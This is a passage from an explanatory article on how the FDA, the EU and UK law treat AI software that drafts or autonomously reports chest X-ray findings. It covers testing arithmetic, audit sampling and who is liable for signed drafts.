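Testing is also far simpler for four categories than for a hundred findings. Sham Sokka of DeepHealth told Palmer that software which writes reports has to be highly specific as well as sensitive. Some arithmetic shows how specific. If a model covers 100 findings, makes its errors independently and is to give fewer than one in ten healthy patients a false finding, its specificity for each finding has to be about 99.9%:

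1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

To show that a model falsely reports a finding in fewer than 0.1% of patients without it, a company would need to test about 3,000 such patients and get no false reports. It would have to do this for each finding, then collect enough patients with each one to measure sensitivity. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that testing every finding separately "would be infeasible". A draft also describes where a finding is, how severe it is and whether it has changed. Eun Kyoung Hong, who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely.

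The FDA has not authorised any drafting tool. In September 2026, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that none of the more than 1,500 AI devices authorised so far used generative AI. The FDA has, however, cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model to talk to patients between appointments but does not read X-rays. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, which may be why the department did not count it. Aidoc and Harrison.ai both described their drafting software as investigational when they announced their designations, in June and late November respectively.

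American patients may nevertheless receive reports that began as AI drafts. Radiology Partners practices and some of Aidoc's customers use the tools in studies approved by ethics boards, Palmer reports, and in June Hartford HealthCare was preparing to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. Northwestern's radiologists have used drafts since 2023.

### How the FDA might evaluate drafting software

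On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper creates no requirements and is not guidance, even in draft. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Key guidance came years after a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices in general.

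The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting unsupervised, and by how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. A chest X-ray draft that a radiologist checks would probably rank low on independence, since it gives information to a specialist. It would rank high on harm, because a false "No pneumothorax" can send a patient home with a collapsed lung. The FDA is also considering whether software is riskier when generalists use it. An emergency doctor who acted on an unsigned draft would be less able to check it than a thoracic radiologist. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how much evidence it would expect for each combination of independence and harm.

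The agency suggests modelling tests of the software on how doctors are assessed, with exams followed by supervised work. A company would first run benchmarks on the finished product, not just on the underlying model. Innolitics lists ten elements that these benchmarks might cover. Five of them correspond to problems with drafts. The examples in the last column are not the FDA's.

| Benchmark element | What the FDA might test | Example in a chest X-ray draft |
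|---|---|---|
| Calibration and uncertainty | False confidence, which would count as a safety failure | "Pneumonia" when a collapsed lobe is equally likely |
| Information gathering and analysis | Completeness, and settling on an answer too early | An effusion reported and a rib fracture left out |
| Measurement | Implausible values | A 5 mm nodule described as 5 cm |
| Communication | Automation bias, among other things | A radiologist accepts a false "No pneumothorax" |
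| Reliability | Repeated runs on the same input | Two drafts of one X-ray disagree about a nodule |

From what is known of the Korean endpoint, a test of calibration would improve on it, because it could show whether findings described as "likely" are present as often as that word implies. None of the ten elements is a separate test for omissions, though a measure of completeness could include them.

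After the benchmarks, the company would confirm performance on real cases. It could use old patient data, shadow use or, most demanding, a prospective study of patients. The M4CXR trial would probably count as one of the least demanding options. Neither old data nor shadow use can measure automation bias, because no radiologist edits the draft. To measure it, the FDA would need at least an experiment in which radiologists sign AI-drafted reports that contain known errors.

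Where no single answer is right, the FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel's consensus or with "a median clinician in practice". The choice matters for X-rays because a model that matched the median radiologist could still miss whatever that radiologist misses. The Mayo Clinic study showed how much one careful reader overlooks that another finds.

The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the monitoring options, which include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real output and watching for drift. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win approval and so has an interest in lighter trials, argues that monitoring finds failures no earlier study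 could predict. That is true of failures caused by a change in X-ray machines or an unannounced update by the supplier of the underlying model. But errors that monitoring finds late may already have harmed patients, and a nodule missing from a signed report may go unnoticed for a year or more.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed medical devices that use generative AI in November 2024 and November 2025. Some in the industry want less regulation. A petition described in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* asks the agency to let companies sell some diagnostic radiology AI without notifying it first. The petition argues that the American process is more burdensome than Europe's and leads companies to offer narrower products in the United States.

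### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis belongs at least in class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the software before the manufacturer can add the CE mark that allows its sale. Lunit's INSIGHT CXR4, which detects 12 chest abnormalities and can flag normal X-rays, has this certification, according to DI Europe's *Lunit INSIGHT CXR4 Gains CE-MDR Certification, Expands AI Capabilities for Chest Imaging*. A drafting tool would need the same assessment.

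The AI Act classes devices that need a notified body as high-risk and adds duties for them. Manufacturers must manage risks, keep logs, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and design the product so that people can oversee it. Under the Act, those people should be able to stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not prescribe a method for countering that bias, such as reading the image before the draft, and awareness alone may not help a radiologist who has 80 X-rays left to read.

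The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, was to apply its duties for high-risk systems to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028.

### The United Kingdom's human signatory

British law is stricter about who reports. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require every imaging examination to have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator, and a human operator to be the final signatory of the report. Autonomous reporting is therefore illegal in the UK, but AI may draft a report as long as a person evaluates the image and signs.

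The regulations define reporting as a recorded clinical evaluation, which includes what the result means for the patient. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT scan after a normal X-ray. A draft that reads "Normal chest X-ray" could describe the image correctly and still be an inadequate report for that patient.

The device needs separate approval from a body designated by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The agency has announced a programme to clarify what evidence AI devices need before sale and how manufacturers should monitor them afterwards. If Parliament allowed autonomous reports, hospitals would also need a way to let patients opt out, because data protection law lets patients object to significant decisions that a machine makes alone.

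### Reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist

Oxipit, the company whose software checked signed reports in the Dutch study, received the first European CE mark for software that autonomously reports chest X-rays with no abnormality. The software is in class IIb, the second-highest of the four main classes. Its task is narrower than drafting, because it separates X-rays it can report as normal from those a radiologist has to read.

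Software that passes only suspected abnormal X-rays to a radiologist is attractive in the UK, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. Nash and colleagues report that studies that set the software to miss as little as possible found sensitivities above 99% but specificities of only 28% to 67%. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software passes to a radiologist. The table applies a sensitivity of 99% to 10,000 X-rays in two settings, with invented shares of abnormal images.

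| | Health checks, 5% abnormal | Emergency department, 50% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays | 500 | 5,000 |
| Abnormal X-rays reported as normal | 5 | 50 |
| Normal X-rays reported without a radiologist | 2,660 to 6,365 | 1,400 to 3,350 |
| Share of automatic reports that are wrong | 0.08% to 0.19% | 1.5% to 3.4% |

The same software would be wrong in at most about one in 500 automatic reports at health checks, but in up to one in 29 in the emergency department. It would also save less work there. These figures cover only abnormalities visible on the X-ray, so missing a cancer too small to show would not count as an error.

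All of this depends on what "normal" means, and there is no agreed definition. An X-ray that is normal for an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease may alarm a doctor if it belongs to a 20-year-old. After surgery, some air or fluid may be expected. One study that Nash and colleagues cite counted an X-ray as normal only if it showed nothing at all, not even a chronic change or a variation in anatomy, and classed those with minor findings as "unremarkable". If the software is allowed to report unremarkable X-rays too, it can handle many more, but a clinician who reads "normal" will not learn about an old scar that could matter later. Nash and colleagues want professional consensus or regulators to settle the definition first, and manufacturers to disclose the one they used.

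Removing the radiologist also removes the usual way of finding mistakes, because there is no human report to compare with the software's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays reported as normal. The sample would have to be large. In the health-check example, the 10,000 X-rays yield five missed abnormalities. If auditors re-read a share f of the automatic reports, the chance that they see none of the five is about (1 − f)⁵. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need f to be 45%:

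(1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05

Re-reading nearly half the reports would cancel much of the saving. With 100,000 X-rays there would be 50 missed abnormalities, and re-reading about 6% of the automatic reports would be enough to find one. A national audit that pooled hospitals' results could therefore work even though one hospital's audit would not. But finding one error shows only that errors happen, and estimating their rate requires finding many more.

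The sample would also keep some normal X-rays in radiologists' lists. Without them, radiologists would spend the day on difficult X-rays and might lose their sense of what normal looks like. Trainees also need normal X-rays to learn from. The public is wary of autonomous AI too. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

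A department can drift towards autonomous reporting without any change in the law if its radiologists sign "normal" drafts after only a glance. British law would still treat the radiologist who signed as the person who evaluated the image.

### Who answers for a signed draft

In practice, the person who signs the report is responsible for it. According to Nash and colleagues, the instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the healthcare professional responsible for every decision that results from using it. Aidoc requires a radiologist to sign every report that First Read drafts.

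This is easiest to defend when the radiologist could have caught the error by checking a sentence, as with an invented pneumothorax. It is harder to defend for omissions, particularly if a hospital buys the software to save time and then expects radiologists to search every image as if they had no draft. It also leaves the manufacturer with little at stake when an update makes the drafts worse. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". The FDA has asked how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should share the monitoring.

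No radiologist signs an autonomous report, so people disagree about who should be responsible for its errors. Some argue that it should be the manufacturer, and others the hospital that chose the software. Nash and colleagues find no established framework for deciding this, and expect future court cases to play an important part.

Those cases will depend on which records departments keep. Suppose a patient's cancer is found a year after a chest X-ray, and the signed report doesn't mention a nodule. If the stored draft mentioned one, the record shows that the radiologist deleted a correct finding. If the draft left it out, the patient's lawyer may look instead at the model's version, the hospital's testing and how long the radiologist had the image open.

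Keeping drafts could also change how radiologists edit them. A radiologist who knows that a deleted finding may be used in court has a reason to keep doubtful findings, perhaps worded as "possible nodule". That would protect some patients but send others for unnecessary CT scans.
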